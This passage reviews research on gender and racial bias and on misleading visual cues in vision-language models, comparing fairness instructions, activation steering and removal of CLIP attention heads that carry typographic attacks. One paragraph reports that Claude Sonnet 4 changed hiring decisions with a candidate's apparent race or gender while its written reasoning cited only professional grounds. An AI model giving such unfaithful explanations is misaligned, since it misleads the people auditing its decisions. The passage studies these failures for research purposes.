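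t = (average for men − average for women) / standard error of the difference,

and counted the question as biased if a gap that large would arise by chance less than once in 1,000 times. With 500 photos of each gender and a typical spread of 20 points, a 10-point gap gives a t of about 7.9. Halving the gap to 5 points gives about 4.0, which still counts as biased. The instruction may therefore have narrowed many gaps without improving the score much. The same is true of the other methods.

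The training objective also limits what the fine-tuning results can show. It penalised the model by

|P(yes) − 0.5| + |P(no) − 0.5|,

so the model did best by giving "yes" and "no" equal probability for everyone. The formula doesn't compare men with women. It teaches the model to have no opinion on such questions, which is reasonable when a photo can't answer them. But it doesn't teach the model to disregard gender while judging something that the photo does show. It may also explain some of the losses on general benchmarks, because a model that learns to spread its probability evenly over answer letters will do worse on other multiple-choice questions.

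### A fairness instruction on four models

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *GGSS*, tested a more direct instruction by telling four VLMs "do NOT let the person's perceived race, ethnicity, or gender influence your answer" and to use only relevant visual evidence. They measured how much the models' estimates of salary and education differed by race, and how strongly race affected which of two versions of a person the models picked as the higher earner. They also measured how much more often the models recognised nurses of one gender than the other. The table shows the change in each bias score. The last column gives the average change from steering, which the next part explains.

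| Model | Estimates by race | Choice of higher earner by race | Nurse gap by gender | Average, instruction | Average, steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixtral-12B | −27% | +16% | 0% | −4% | −55% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | −2% | −19% | +13% | −3% | −60% |
| LLaVA-1.6-Vicuna-7B | +85% | no initial bias | −42% | +21% | −90% |
| LLaVA-1.6-Mistral-7B | −66% | no initial bias | −8% | −37% | −80% |

The instruction lowered six of the ten scores that had room to fall, raised three and left one unchanged. The two LLaVA models have the same design but use different language models. The instruction moved their race estimates in opposite directions, so a developer could not have predicted one model's result from the other's.

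Some of the smaller changes may be noise. The nurse scores move in steps of 0.025, which suggests about 40 photos per gender, so Qwen3-VL's 13% increase may amount to only two answers. The 85% increase is also hard to interpret because the score measures how far apart the groups' answers are but not which group the model favours. The instruction could have strengthened the original bias or overcorrected and produced a larger bias in the other direction.

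### Steering away from race and gender

Steering at test time began with a narrower aim, which was to stop models from commenting on people's race or appearance. Ratzlaff, Olson and colleagues (2024), in *Debiasing Large Vision-Language Models by Ablating Protected Attribute Representations*, recorded LLaVA-1.5's activations when it produced such comments and when it produced ordinary text. The difference between the two averages, scaled to length one, gave a direction **a**. They then removed that direction from each activation vector **h**:

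**h**′ = **h** − (**a** · **h**)**a**.

On real photos, mentions of race or ethnicity fell by about 62%, with a wide margin of error (29 points either way). The descriptions matched the photos as often as before.

Their follow-up, *Debias your Large Multi-Modal Model at Test-Time via Non-Contrastive Visual Attribute Steering* (Ratzlaff, Olson and colleagues, 2024), compared steering with prompts. After the model answered, the prompts told it either to rewrite its answer without bias or to list the biases in the answer and then rewrite it. The table gives mentions per 1,000 answers about COCO photos, counted by GPT-4o.

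| Method | LLaVA-1.5: race | LLaVA-1.5: gender | Llama-3.2: race | Llama-3.2: gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82 | 2,689 | 202 | 3,396 |
| Rewrite | 127 | 2,639 | 125 | 1,180 |
| List biases, then rewrite | 162 | 2,521 | 155 | 488 |
| Steering | 17 | 2,269 | 69 | 3,589 |

For race, steering worked best in both models. For gender in Llama-3.2, the prompts worked far better, and steering slightly increased the mentions. But a second count, based on a list of words and phrases, gave the opposite result, with mentions rising from 607 to 1,663 with the second prompt and falling to 329 with steering. Because the two counts disagree, the ranking for gender is unsettled.

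Counting how often a model mentions a cue also doesn't measure how much it relies on that cue. A model can avoid the word "woman" and still suggest a lower salary, or mention that someone is a woman without this affecting the rest of its answer.

Sun and colleagues steered models to change their judgements. They ran Chen and colleagues' edited photos through each model and recorded how the image vectors shifted when only the face changed. The main directions of those shifts represent race or gender. For each new photo, their method, GGSS, rotates the image vectors away from these directions without changing their length. The stronger the sign of race or gender in a vector, the further GGSS rotates it.

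GGSS reduced average bias more than the instruction did on all four models, and it changed accuracy on a general benchmark by at most 0.6 points. The comparison somewhat favours steering, because Sun and colleagues tuned its strength on the same tests they reported and did not tune the instruction this way. When they tuned the strength on half of the people and tested on the other half, bias fell by 27% to 34% on Pixtral and by 34% to 41% on Qwen3-VL. These reductions are smaller than those in the table but still much larger than the instruction's.

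Steering has a cost that the general benchmark doesn't reveal. Sun and colleagues asked the steered Qwen3-VL to identify each person's race or gender.

| Steering strength | Race identified | Change in race bias | Gender identified | Change in nurse gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.0% | – | 97.5% | – |
| Moderate | 76.2% | −55% | 96.3% | −6% |
| Full | 20.0% | −65% | 42.5% | −56% |

At moderate strength, the model relied much less on race in its estimates but could still identify race. Its reliance on gender fell sharply only at a strength where it could no longer identify gender better than by guessing.

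Because GGSS changes the image vectors before the model combines them with the prompt, it can't on its own make the model use a cue for some prompts and ignore it for others. A developer whose users sometimes need a description of a person's appearance would have to use a moderate steering strength or turn steering off for those requests.

### Hiring tests without pictures

The clearest evidence that testing instructions in simple settings can mislead comes from a text-only study, *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025). Karvonen and Marks gave language models real résumés, changing only the name and other signs of race or gender, and had the models decide whether to interview the candidate. Every prompt included one of four anti-bias instructions, one of which explicitly ruled out favouring historically disadvantaged groups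 as well as discriminating against them.

In the simple version of the test, the four open models showed gaps of less than about two percentage points between Black and White candidates. Karvonen and Marks then added the employer's name, the location and a description of company culture taken from its careers page. With details about Meta, the gap for Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 points to 11. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points. Brief reasoning before the decision removed the bias in these commercial models, but the bias returned when the prompt included an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates.

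The gaps consistently favoured Black and female candidates. The main experiments had no condition without an instruction, so they can't show whether the instructions caused these gaps by overcorrecting, had stopped working, or were still reducing a larger bias. Removing the passages about diversity from Meta's text made little difference.

Karvonen and Marks also edited the open models' activations. They found directions for race and gender from a separate set of synthetic examples, then moved each activation to the midpoint between the two groups along those directions:

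**v**′ = **v** − (**v** · **u** − b)**u**,

where **u** is the direction and b is the midpoint. Setting the value to zero instead badly damaged the Gemma-3 models. With the edit, the gaps were usually below 1 point and always below 2.5, including when a résumé hinted at race only through a college affiliation. Accuracy on a general knowledge test fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points. The edit could also change how selective a model was. In the realistic setting, Gemma-3 12B's average acceptance rate rose from 53.5% to 67.0%.

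The finding about context probably applies to VLMs too, because a fairness instruction also competes with everything else in the prompt in their language component. Neither Girrbach and colleagues nor Sun and colleagues added this kind of context, so their results may overstate how well an instruction would work in a real hiring system. The success of GGSS is some evidence that editing internal directions also works for images.

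The résumé tests favoured Black and female candidates, while the models in Chen and colleagues' audit usually gave higher salary estimates to men and to White people. Estimating what someone earns is a different task from deciding whom to interview, and a model could estimate salaries by repeating real inequalities in pay. A developer can delete a name from a résumé, but a face conveys race, gender and age together, and this information is spread across many image vectors. A direction learned from names may not capture all of it.

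### How an unfair model can pass an audit

A model can use gender in every answer and still recommend the same average salary for men and women. Suppose it recommends $10,000 less for female chief executives than for male ones, and $10,000 more for female nurses than for male ones. With equal numbers of people in all four groups, the average gap is zero. Chen and colleagues found that the direction of the salary gap varied between occupations, so they calculated it separately for each one.

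Averages can also conceal a difference in the spread of answers. If a model puts every man in the middle salary bracket but splits women evenly between the lowest and highest, the average may be the same for both. Chen and colleagues therefore also compared how often each group received each answer, using Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero if the frequencies are identical and largest if the groups never receive the same answer. They found cases where the divergence was substantial even though the averages were close.

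Audits usually leave out refusals, which can make a model look fairer than it is. Chen and colleagues discarded 19.2% of their pairwise comparisons, mostly because the model refused to choose. The share they kept was similar for men and women and varied only modestly by race, so refusals probably didn't create the overall pattern. But the differences were larger for questions about safety. A model that answers questions about one group but refuses them about another is treating the groups unequally, so audits should report refusals by group.

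"Unsure" is sometimes the best answer, such as when a model is asked whether a stranger is greedy. Yet 12 of the 22 models in Girrbach and colleagues' audit chose it less than 15% of the time. An instruction that made "unsure" more common for everyone would improve those answers, but the model might still decide unfairly when it had to choose.

A model that answers poorly can also appear unbiased. DeepSeek-VL2 gave nearly the same answer to every multiple-choice question in Chen and colleagues' audit, so its answers hardly varied by race. In Sun and colleagues' tests, one of the rival steering methods cut LLaVA-1.6-Vicuna-7B's race bias score to zero, but its accuracy on the general benchmark fell from 37.3% to 2.9%.

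A model's explanations cannot replace these comparisons. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés for which Claude Sonnet 4 changed its decision when the candidate's apparent race or gender changed. Its written reasoning never mentioned race or gender and gave ordinary professional grounds for both decisions.

Measurements inside the model need the same care. In *Mechanism-Level Evaluation for Vision-Language Models*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked questions such as whether a photo of a male doctor showed a "female doctor". On COCO photos, LLaVA-1.5-13B gave "yes" an average probability of 1.6%. When the researchers mixed in activations from the same question with the correct gender, the average rose to 62.9%. They interpret such differences as hidden associations. But "yes" is the right answer to the question that supplied those activations, so the probability could rise in an unbiased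 model too.

Zhao and colleagues also tested whether this method could show where to intervene. Across six layers of LLaVA-1.5-7B, the effect of replacing a layer's activations correlated only weakly (0.33) with how much bias an intervention there removed. Intervening at the layer with the second-largest replacement effect barely reduced bias.

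## Probing and steering the language component

Suppose a VLM is shown a blue banana and answers "yellow". Either the information about the colour was lost before the language component could use it, or the language component received it and gave the remembered colour anyway. An instruction to trust the picture can help only in the second case. The VLMBias probe investigated which case applies, but in a small model that was also poor at counting. Recoloured objects make a cleaner test because naming a colour is easy.

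Many of these tests use Visual CounterFact, a dataset that Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Pixels Versus Priors*. They took photos of 575 everyday objects and changed only the hue, so that a strawberry turns blue but keeps its texture and shading. Other pictures reverse the usual relative sizes of two objects, for example by showing a fly larger than a strawberry.

### Blue bananas in ten models

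Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (2026), in *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*, showed 493 recoloured objects to ten open VLMs, the largest with 72 billion parameters. They used the logit lens to track how each object's original and new colours competed as answers across the model's layers. A logit is the score a model gives each possible next token before converting the scores into probabilities. The logit lens applies the model's output step to the vector at an earlier layer to estimate roughly what the model would answer if it stopped there.

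On average, the visible colour overtook the familiar one between 36% and 71% of the way through the layers, depending on the model. At the last layer, the visible colour had the higher logit for 58% to 96% of the pictures. With leg counts, by contrast, the familiar answer nearly always won. In two of the three families tested, larger versions favoured the visible colour more often. Qwen2-VL, for example, did so for 75% of the pictures with 7 billion parameters and 96% with 72 billion.

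The researchers then tested whether the models had failed to encode the altered colour when they gave the familiar answer. They measured the distance between a model's vectors for the recoloured picture and for the original, which should have been much smaller in the failures if the colour had been lost. The average distance in the successes was only 0.81 to 1.20 times that in the failures. Linear probes also detected the altered colour a tenth of the way through each model tested, with almost equal confidence in successes and failures.

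Nooralahzadeh and colleagues conclude that the models perceive the colour but choose the wrong answer, which they call an arbitration failure. The probes are good evidence that information about the change reaches the language component, but not that the models use it. The researchers acknowledge that the probes may partly detect features that go along with the colour change.

The division into successes and failures is also imprecise. The paper counts a picture as a success if the visible colour has a higher final logit than the familiar one. InternVL2-8B failed on 42% of the pictures by this measure, but it answered 83.6% of 293 pictures correctly in a later test on the same dataset, so it probably answered many of its "failures" correctly. The paper also reports that the final gap between the two logits predicts a model's success rate, with a correlation of 0.847 across seven models. The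 two measures were bound to be related, because success is defined by which logit is higher.

### Swapping in a yellow banana

To test what causes the answer, the researchers used activation patching, replacing a model's activations for the blue banana at one layer with its activations for the yellow banana. Across nine models, with 100 pictures each, replacing the activations at every position changed 60% to 84% of answers from the visible colour to the familiar one. Replacing only the image positions had nearly the same effect in most models, while replacing only the text positions changed at most 2% of answers. Replacing only the last position changed at most 1%, probably because information about the blue was still available to later layers from the image positions.

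This shows where the model holds the colour information at that layer, but it doesn't show that remembered colour overrides visual input. The inserted activations come from a picture of a yellow banana, so "yellow" is both the remembered colour and the colour those activations represent. Activations from a picture of a green banana would separate the two, because the answer "green" would match the inserted colour and "yellow" would match the remembered one.

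Patching shows only that a set of activations is enough to produce an answer. The model may normally reach that answer in another way.

### Building a steering vector

Nooralahzadeh and colleagues also tried to correct the wrong answers with activation steering. They used 200 objects to build the vector and the other 293 to test it. For each picture, they averaged the activations at one layer over all positions. They then subtracted the mean for the original pictures from the mean for the altered ones:

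**d** = mean(**h** for altered pictures) − mean(**h** for originals).

While the model answered a new question, they added this vector to the activation at every position, with a strength α:

**h**′ = **h** + α**d**.

Suppose an activation has only two numbers. Two altered pictures give (2, 4) and (4, 6), with a mean of (3, 5). Their originals give (1, 3) and (3, 3), with a mean of (2, 3). The steering vector is then (3, 5) − (2, 3) = (1, 2).

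Suppose also that the model names the visible colour whenever the second number is larger than the first. A new picture of a blue banana gives (4, 3), so the model answers "yellow". With α = 2, the activation becomes (4, 3) + 2 × (1, 2) = (6, 7), and the answer changes to "blue".

The same example shows how steering can correct an answer without reducing reliance on a cue. If blurring the banana's outline to make the object harder to recognise changed the unsteered activation from (4, 3) to (3, 5), the second number minus the first would rise from −1 to 2. The familiar outline therefore lowers this difference by 3. With steering, the sharp picture gives (6, 7) and the blurred one (5, 9). The difference rises from 1 to 4, so the outline still lowers it by 3.

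In a real model, the later layers aren't linear, so steering could change the outline's influence. Researchers would have to check this by altering the cue while steering is on. The midpoint edit that Karvonen and Marks used erases the differences along a direction instead of shifting every activation equally, as steering does.

The table shows how much steering helped at each model's best layer. The second version of steering uses a sparse autoencoder, a small network that represents an activation as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at once. The researchers strengthened 50 features that were more active for altered pictures and weakened 50 that were more active for originals.

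| Model | Accuracy without steering | Simple steering | Answers corrected / spoiled | Autoencoder steering | Answers corrected / spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 86.0% | 87.4% | 6 / 2 | 88.1% | 6 / 0 |
| InternVL2-8B | 83.6% | 87.0% | 16 / 6 | 87.4% | 14 / 3 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 88.4% | 91.8% | 11 / 1 | 90.4% | 8 / 2 |

Steering reduced errors by a tenth to three tenths. This may overstate the effect, because the researchers tried five layers and several strengths and reported the best layer. LLaVA's gain from simple steering was a net four pictures, which could be chance.

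Steering worked best in early layers. In InternVL2, simple steering added 3.4 points at layer 3 but only 0.3 at layer 26, near where the visible colour overtook the familiar one. But the VLM-Fix experiments had some success steering the last 12 layers, so the best place to intervene seems to depend on the task and the method.

All the test pictures were recoloured, so the vector's effect with ordinary ones is untested. Since the vector averages over many colours, it can't represent "blue" specifically. It may push the model away from an object's familiar colour, which would cause errors on a yellow banana.

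### What colour are most strawberries?

Nooralahzadeh and colleagues built their vector from two sets of pictures. Golovanevsky and colleagues kept the picture the same and changed the prompt, which bears more directly on instructions. They showed a blue strawberry and asked either "What color is this strawberry?" or "What color are most strawberries?" In the second question, the word "most" means the model should set aside the picture, which is a misleading cue.

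The models often didn't ignore the cue when told to. The table gives accuracy on the colour questions, and the last column gives the share of wrong answers that steering changed to the familiar colour.

| Model | "Most", original picture | "Most", altered picture | "This", altered picture | Wrong answers corrected by steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Next-7B | 84.2% | 37.9% | 81.7% | 57.2% |
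| Qwen2-VL-7B | 87.1% | 47.5% | 83.7% | 56.8% |
| Janus-Pro-7B | 84.5% | 43.3% | 82.6% | 46.3% |

The altered picture lowered accuracy on the "most" question by 40 to 46 points. The wording still had a large effect. For the same pictures, answers to the "this" question mostly gave the visible colour, while a good share of answers to the "most" question gave the familiar one. A more explicit instruction, such as "ignore the picture", might have worked better, but the researchers didn't test one.

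To steer towards memory, they took each altered picture's activation at the last text token under "most", subtracted the activation under "this", and averaged the differences:

**s** = mean(**h** with "most" − **h** with "this").

They reversed the subtraction to steer the model towards the picture. In both cases, they added the vector at the last token in several consecutive layers. The vector is the average internal effect of changing the prompt, so adding it to a "most" question amplifies an instruction already in the prompt. This corrected about half of the answers that the instruction alone had left wrong.

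If steering changed none of the correct answers, LLaVA-Next's accuracy on the altered pictures would rise from 37.9% to about 73%. This is a best case, because the reported rates cover only initially wrong answers, not correct ones that steering may have made wrong. The researchers also seem to have built the vectors, chosen the layers and measured the results on the same pictures.

Steering towards the picture worked better, changing 90–94% of familiar colours to visible ones. Size was harder to steer in both directions. Steering towards memory corrected only 28% of LLaVA-Next's size errors.

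Golovanevsky and colleagues attribute steering's advantage over prompts to a larger shift in attention. In LLaVA-Next, changing "most" to "this" in the prompt raised attention to the image by up to 13%, while steering raised it by up to 40%. The two effects were closer in the other direction, where steering lowered attention to the image by 15.6% and the prompt by 13.1%. In Janus-Pro they were closer still, at 11.0% and 10.2%. Steering still corrected about half of the errors in both models, so the amount of attention on the image can't be the whole explanation.

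### Prompts and steering on the same questions

*Evaluating and Steering Modality Preferences in Multi-modal LLMs* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) makes the most direct comparison between instructing a model and steering it. Each of its 2,000 test items pairs a photo with a short passage that contradicts it. For example, the photo might show a cake shaped like a fire engine while the passage describes a police car. The model chooses between the photo's answer and the passage's, and its choice counts only if it stays the same when the order of the options is reversed.

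The researchers built a vector by subtracting the activations for "answer the question based on the vision context" from those for the same request about the text. They scaled it to roughly the size of a normal activation and added it to all tokens at one layer. The table gives the share of answers that followed the target source, which was always the one the model tended to neglect.

| Model and wanted source | No instruction | Instruction | Step-by-step reasoning | Four examples | Steering |
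|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, passage | 35.4% | 37.7% | 55.6% | 61.1% | 63.6% |
| InternVL3-8B, passage | 20.9% | 31.6% | 36.7% | 38.2% | 42.8% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, photo | 15.3% | 32.3% | 34.2% | 17.2% | 48.1% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B, photo | 37.5% | 52.8% | 53.1% | 49.8% | 57.1% |

Steering beat the plain instruction on all four models, by 4 to 26 points. Its lead over the best prompt was smaller, at 2.5 to 4.6 points on three models and 13.9 on Qwen2-VL. The OneVision row deserves less weight because the paper gives a different starting figure for that model, 20.9%, elsewhere.

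An instruction alone can also work very well. When the researchers told InternVL3-14B to answer from the photo, the share of answers that followed the photo rose from 45.8% to 88.2%. The same kind of instruction raised the share from 22.6% to 60.9% for LLaVA-1.6-34B, but only from 7.2% to 16.0% for LLaVA-1.6-7B. The share barely changed for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, going from 52.2% to 51.4%. Like the shape and texture prompts, these prompts specify which evidence to use.

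Steering requires a model whose activations already change in response to the instruction. The method failed on LLaVA-1.5-7B, which the researchers attributed to that model's poor instruction following. If the activations barely differ between two contrasting instructions, subtracting one set from the other gives no useful steering direction.

The steering strength also has to be chosen carefully. Doubling it cut OneVision's score from 57.1% to 3.9% and left the model unable to produce normal language. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score peaked at 76.0% at one and a half times the standard strength, then fell to 45.8% at double.

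Gains were modest on a separate benchmark that paired questions about a picture with misleading text. Qwen2-VL-7B's accuracy was 6.0% with no intervention, 9.8% with the instruction and 18.4% with steering.

A fixed vector also favours the same source for every question, so it can't make a model use sources selectively. Zhang and colleagues tried to solve this by choosing a source for each question, using pairs in which they had degraded either the photo or the passage. They removed each source in turn and judged the more reliable one to be the one whose removal lowered the probability of the model's answer more. This was right 85.3% of the time. Steering towards the chosen source raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy from 49.1% to 58.2%, compared with 62.7% when the researchers supplied the right choice. But the method can fail when a model relies on a misleading cue, because removing that cue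 would also lower the probability a lot.

### What an instruction changes inside

Steering shows that changing a model's activations can change its answer, but not how a successful instruction does so. Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026) studied how instructions do this in five models from three families in *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*. They paired each recoloured picture with two prompts, one asking what colour the object was "here" and the other what colour it was "usually". Accuracy on the "usually" question ranged from 17.7% for Qwen2.5-VL-3B to 55.7% for the 7-billion-parameter version.

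They copied activations between the two runs and measured how far the answer moved:

restoration = (patched − target) / (source − target).

Each term is the logit of the familiar colour minus the logit of the visible one. The source is the run that supplies the activation, and the target is the run that receives it. If the difference is −4 under "here" and 2 under "usually", and patching from "usually" into "here" moves it to −1, restoration is (−1 + 4) / (2 + 4) = 0.5, which means the patch has moved the difference halfway to its value under "usually".

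This identified a small group of attention heads, the parallel units that carry out attention within a layer. They made up 2.5% to 4.8% of all heads and were mostly in the second half of the model. Some control the flow of information, while others directly raise the score of the answer.

The researchers then tested whether the model needs these heads, which patching alone can't show. With "usually" in the prompt, setting the heads' outputs to zero changed 68% to 96% of the familiar answers to the visible colour. With "here", it changed only 0.8% to 7.5% of answers, so the edit hadn't just damaged the model. The word "usually" had therefore worked by bringing in the remembered colour, while the visible colour remained available.

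Lietzow and colleagues analysed only pictures for which both prompts had worked, fewer than one in five for Qwen2.5-VL-3B, so their results explain successful instructions better than failed ones. The role of attention may also depend on the kind of conflict. *When Seeing Overrides Knowing* (2025) tested conflicts between pictures and common sense, using prompts that didn't say which source to use. In those tests, attention pushed answers towards the picture, while the feed-forward parts of each layer pushed them towards memory.

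A later paper, *Instruction Anchor* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), traced how models such as Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3-8B process instructions to follow either a picture or a contradictory passage. Early layers carry information from both sources into the instruction's tokens, whichever source the instruction names. Deeper layers then strengthen the answer from the named source. Blocking the flow into the tokens that name the source did much more harm than blocking it into nearby tokens about the answer's format, so position alone doesn't explain the effect. Amplifying a small set of attention heads corrected up to about 60% of the cases in which the model had followed the wrong source.

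If instructions generally work this way, a probe will often still detect the unwanted cue after an instruction has succeeded. It could also detect the cue in the instruction's own tokens, since early layers move information from both sources into them.

In *TRAPSBench*, Pramono, Cai and Kulkarni (2026) compared a model's activations with and without an instruction to answer "I don't know" when the evidence was insufficient. Their benchmark has pairs of simulated physics videos, and one video in each pair hides the outcome behind a wall or stops too early to show it. At one layer of Qwen3-VL-8B, they subtracted the mean activation for answerable questions from the mean for unanswerable ones. The instruction left the direction of this difference nearly unchanged, with cosine similarities of 0.94 to 0.97 between the directions with and without it. However, this is a different task from ignoring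 a cue.

The model therefore distinguished the two kinds of question in almost the same way under both prompts. But subtracting one mean from the other cancels anything the instruction adds equally to both. If the instruction shifts the means from **a** and **b** to **a** + **c** and **b** + **c**, the difference is still **a** − **b**, however large **c** is. The instruction may therefore have changed the model's internal state in ways that don't affect this difference.

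Steering suggests that the instruction did change how the model used the distinction. Adding the direction on answerable questions raised the rate of "I don't know" answers from 11% to 54% with the instruction, but only from 0% to 1% without it. Pramono and colleagues describe the prompt as a gate on the output, but this effect was weaker in Gemma 4 E4B and absent in LLaVA-NeXT-Video-7B, where steering raised the rate to 50% with or without the instruction.

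## Editing the vision encoder to suppress written text

Instructions and steering in the language component act on image vectors that already encode any words in the photo. Several research groups have instead edited the vision encoder so that it passes on less of the writing. Most of this work uses CLIP on its own to match images with captions, a task where success is easy to measure.

### How written words reach the image summary

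CLIP's encoder represents an image as one vector for each patch, plus an extra vector called the class token. In each layer, attention heads add information from the patches to the class token. After the last layer, CLIP compares the class token with the captions. A written word can therefore mislead CLIP only if some heads carry information about it from the patches to the class token.

Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Dyslexify*, located these heads. They first trained linear probes on the class token at every layer of several CLIP models, some to identify the object in the photo and others to identify a misleading word pasted onto it. Accuracy on the object rose gradually across the layers, while accuracy on the word stayed low through the first half, then climbed steeply to more than 99% at the last layer of every model. The attention steps raised accuracy and the feed-forward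 steps between them tended to lower it, so the researchers looked for the source among the attention heads.

They pasted text along the bottom of 10,000 photos that contained little writing of their own. For each head, they calculated how much of the class token's attention to the patches fell on the text:

score = sum over photos of (attention on text patches / attention on all patches).

Suppose that, in one head, the class token gives 0.3 of its attention to a photo's text patches, 0.1 to its other patches and 0.6 to itself. The photo then adds 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.1) = 0.75 to the head's score. Most heads showed no preference for text, but a few scored more than two standard deviations above the mean. These were all in the second half of the model, and the word probe's accuracy began to climb only after the layers that contained them.

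In the smallest model's highest-scoring head, the class token attended more to the patches when the photo contained text and more to itself when it didn't. Some ordinary photos also produced this stronger attention to the patches, and these turned out to contain watermarks or copyright tags.

### Dyslexify step by step

A high score doesn't prove that a head does harm. Because the text was always at the bottom, a head that simply favours the bottom edge would score highly too. Dyslexify therefore checks each head's effect on accuracy before removing it:

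1. Rank all the heads by score.
2. Starting from the top, switch off the next head and measure accuracy on plain photos and on photos with misleading words.
3. If accuracy on the misleading photos doesn't improve, switch the head back on and move to the next one. Stop after ten such heads in a row.
4. If it does improve, leave the head off, unless accuracy on plain photos is now a full percentage point or more below the original model's. In that case, switch the head back on and stop.

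The method switches off a head by setting its contribution to the class token to zero. It leaves the patch vectors unchanged and involves no training. It switched off 8 of the 144 heads in the smallest model and 29 of 288 in the next size up, the largest share in any of the five models.

The edit raised accuracy on photos with a pasted word by 17 to 22 points. The second-smallest model went from 51.9% to 72.2%. Although the researchers had chosen the heads using digitally pasted words, accuracy also rose by 12 to 17 points on RTA-100, a set of 1,000 photos with real notes. On plain photos of 100 kinds of object, no model lost more than 0.7 points. The largest loss on any ordinary test was 1.7 points, on telling aircraft models apart.

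Hufe and colleagues also varied the strength of the effect by setting the share of the class token's attention that went to itself in the selected heads and rescaling the rest. The larger this share, the less often the written word misled the model. This is good evidence that these heads carry the misleading information and don't merely respond to it.

A further test applied the method to a CLIP model adapted to classify skin lesions. On one set of melanoma photos, misleading text lowered accuracy from 84.1% to 62.1%. Removing the heads raised accuracy on the photos with text to 81.4% and did not lower it on the photos without text.

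### Earlier defences and sparse features

Earlier defences required training. In 2022, Joanna Materzyńska and colleagues trained a projection to filter spelling out of CLIP's output, but in a later comparison it lowered average accuracy on ten ordinary datasets from 61.6% to 49.5%. *Defense-Prefix for Preventing Typographic Attacks on CLIP* (Azuma and Matsui, 2023) instead trains a single vector and inserts it before the object's name in each caption. This lowered accuracy on the same datasets by only 0.6 points and raised accuracy on images containing real notes from 46.8% to 64.5%. Because the prefix changes only the captions, it can't protect a VLM that uses only CLIP's image encoder.

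Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, edited features instead of heads. They used a sparse autoencoder to represent the last layer's activations as combinations of 49,152 features. They selected the features whose average activation was clearly higher on photos with misleading words than on the same photos without them. They then added features that pointed in similar directions, which brought the selection to 495, about 1% of all the features, and set them all to zero.

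Editing the encoder raised accuracy from 66% to 72% on RTA-100 and from 54% to 79% on Materzyńska's smaller set of photos with sticky notes. Accuracy on ordinary photos fell by 0.7 points. The trained prefix did slightly better on both sets, at 73% and 83%. Combining the two methods gave 73% and 88%, so on the smaller set each corrected some errors that the other missed.

The same technique was much less effective against misleading backgrounds. Joseph and colleagues used photos of land birds and water birds, with some birds pasted onto the wrong kind of scenery. On the hardest combination of bird and background, accuracy rose only from 22.4% to 24.6% at the best layer. It reached 36.6% when they allowed accuracy on other combinations to drop by up to 4%. Written words may be unusually easy to remove because a small set of heads and features carries much of the information about them.

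### Choosing heads by what they pass on

Dyslexify ranks heads by where the class token attends, but a head can attend to a word and pass on something else, such as the word's colour. *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (July 2026) also takes into account what the head passes on.

A head's output is a weighted average of vectors from the patches, with attention as the weights. The method picks a random direction in the space of those vectors and measures how far each patch's vector points that way. If A is the attention on a patch, V is that patch's value along the direction and F is the attention-weighted average of V over all patches, then

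attribution = A × (V − F).

This is the rate at which the head's output along the direction would grow if the patch's attention score rose. It is positive when a patch contributes more than the average. Suppose a text patch has A = 0.5 and V = 4, and two other patches have A = 0.3 and 0.2 and V = 3 and 0. The average is F = 2.9, so the attributions are 0.55, 0.03 and −0.58. The method sets negative values to zero and compares the mean for text patches with the mean for the rest:

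text share = 0.55 / (0.55 + 0.015) = 0.97.

The method averages this share over many random directions and 1,280 images with text added at the margins. It then selects heads in the last fifth of the layers that score at least about one standard deviation above their layer's mean. The images need no object labels, and the search takes less than a minute per model.

In ViT-H/14, one of the larger CLIP models, the edit raised object accuracy on RTA-100 from 53.4% to 76.2% and reduced how often the model chose the written word from 42.0% to 14.4%. Fine-tuning can teach a model to treat a pasted word as evidence against an answer, as may have happened with RIO-Bench. Removing heads doesn't teach the model to do this, so the improvement is better evidence that the model relies less on the word.

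In November 2026, *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) presented a way to find the heads without adding text to the images. The method trains a network to break each head's output into sparse features, then collects the photos that activate each feature most strongly. A feature for Siamese cats picks out photos that look alike, while a feature for writing picks out product labels, book covers and watermarks, which otherwise have little in common. The clarity score measures how alike a feature's photos are by averaging the cosine similarity between CLIP's vectors for every pair of them. Heads whose features have unusually low clarity probably carry writing.

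The table gives averages over five CLIP models. "Generated scenes" are photos to which an image editor added writing such as neon signs and billboards.

| Defence | Plain photos | RTA-100 | Generated scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.5% | 55.1% | 57.7% |
| Defense-Prefix | 81.4% | 63.6% | 70.1% |
| Dyslexify | 81.3% | 67.0% | 72.8% |
| Random directions (July) | 81.0% | 71.7% | 77.0% |
| Clarity score (November) | 80.5% | 69.9% | 75.3% |
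| Text share with trained features (November) | 81.1% | 70.8% | 76.7% |

The Dyslexify figures come from a rerun that used much less data than the original. With the full data, Dyslexify scored 68.5% on RTA-100. The trained features were no better than random directions at choosing heads, so the November method's main advantage is that the clarity score requires no labels or added text.

Liu and colleagues report gains of "up to 46.9%" with a loss of up to 1% on ordinary photos. The 46.9% is the best of 20 results for the clarity score, from ViT-H/14 on Materzyńska's photos, where accuracy rose from 39.4% to 86.2%. Dyslexify and the July paper both report about 46% for the unedited model on this set, so a low starting point may account for some of the gain. The clarity score added about 21 points on average across all five models and four tests. The 1% loss is an average, and the largest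 model lost 3.3 points.

Liu and colleagues also removed 20 random sets of heads per model from the same late layers. On average, this changed accuracy on the generated scenes by −5 to +8 points, and it did far more damage on plain photos. The choice of heads clearly matters in CLIP, although in the largest model the best random set came within 0.2 points of the set chosen by clarity score.

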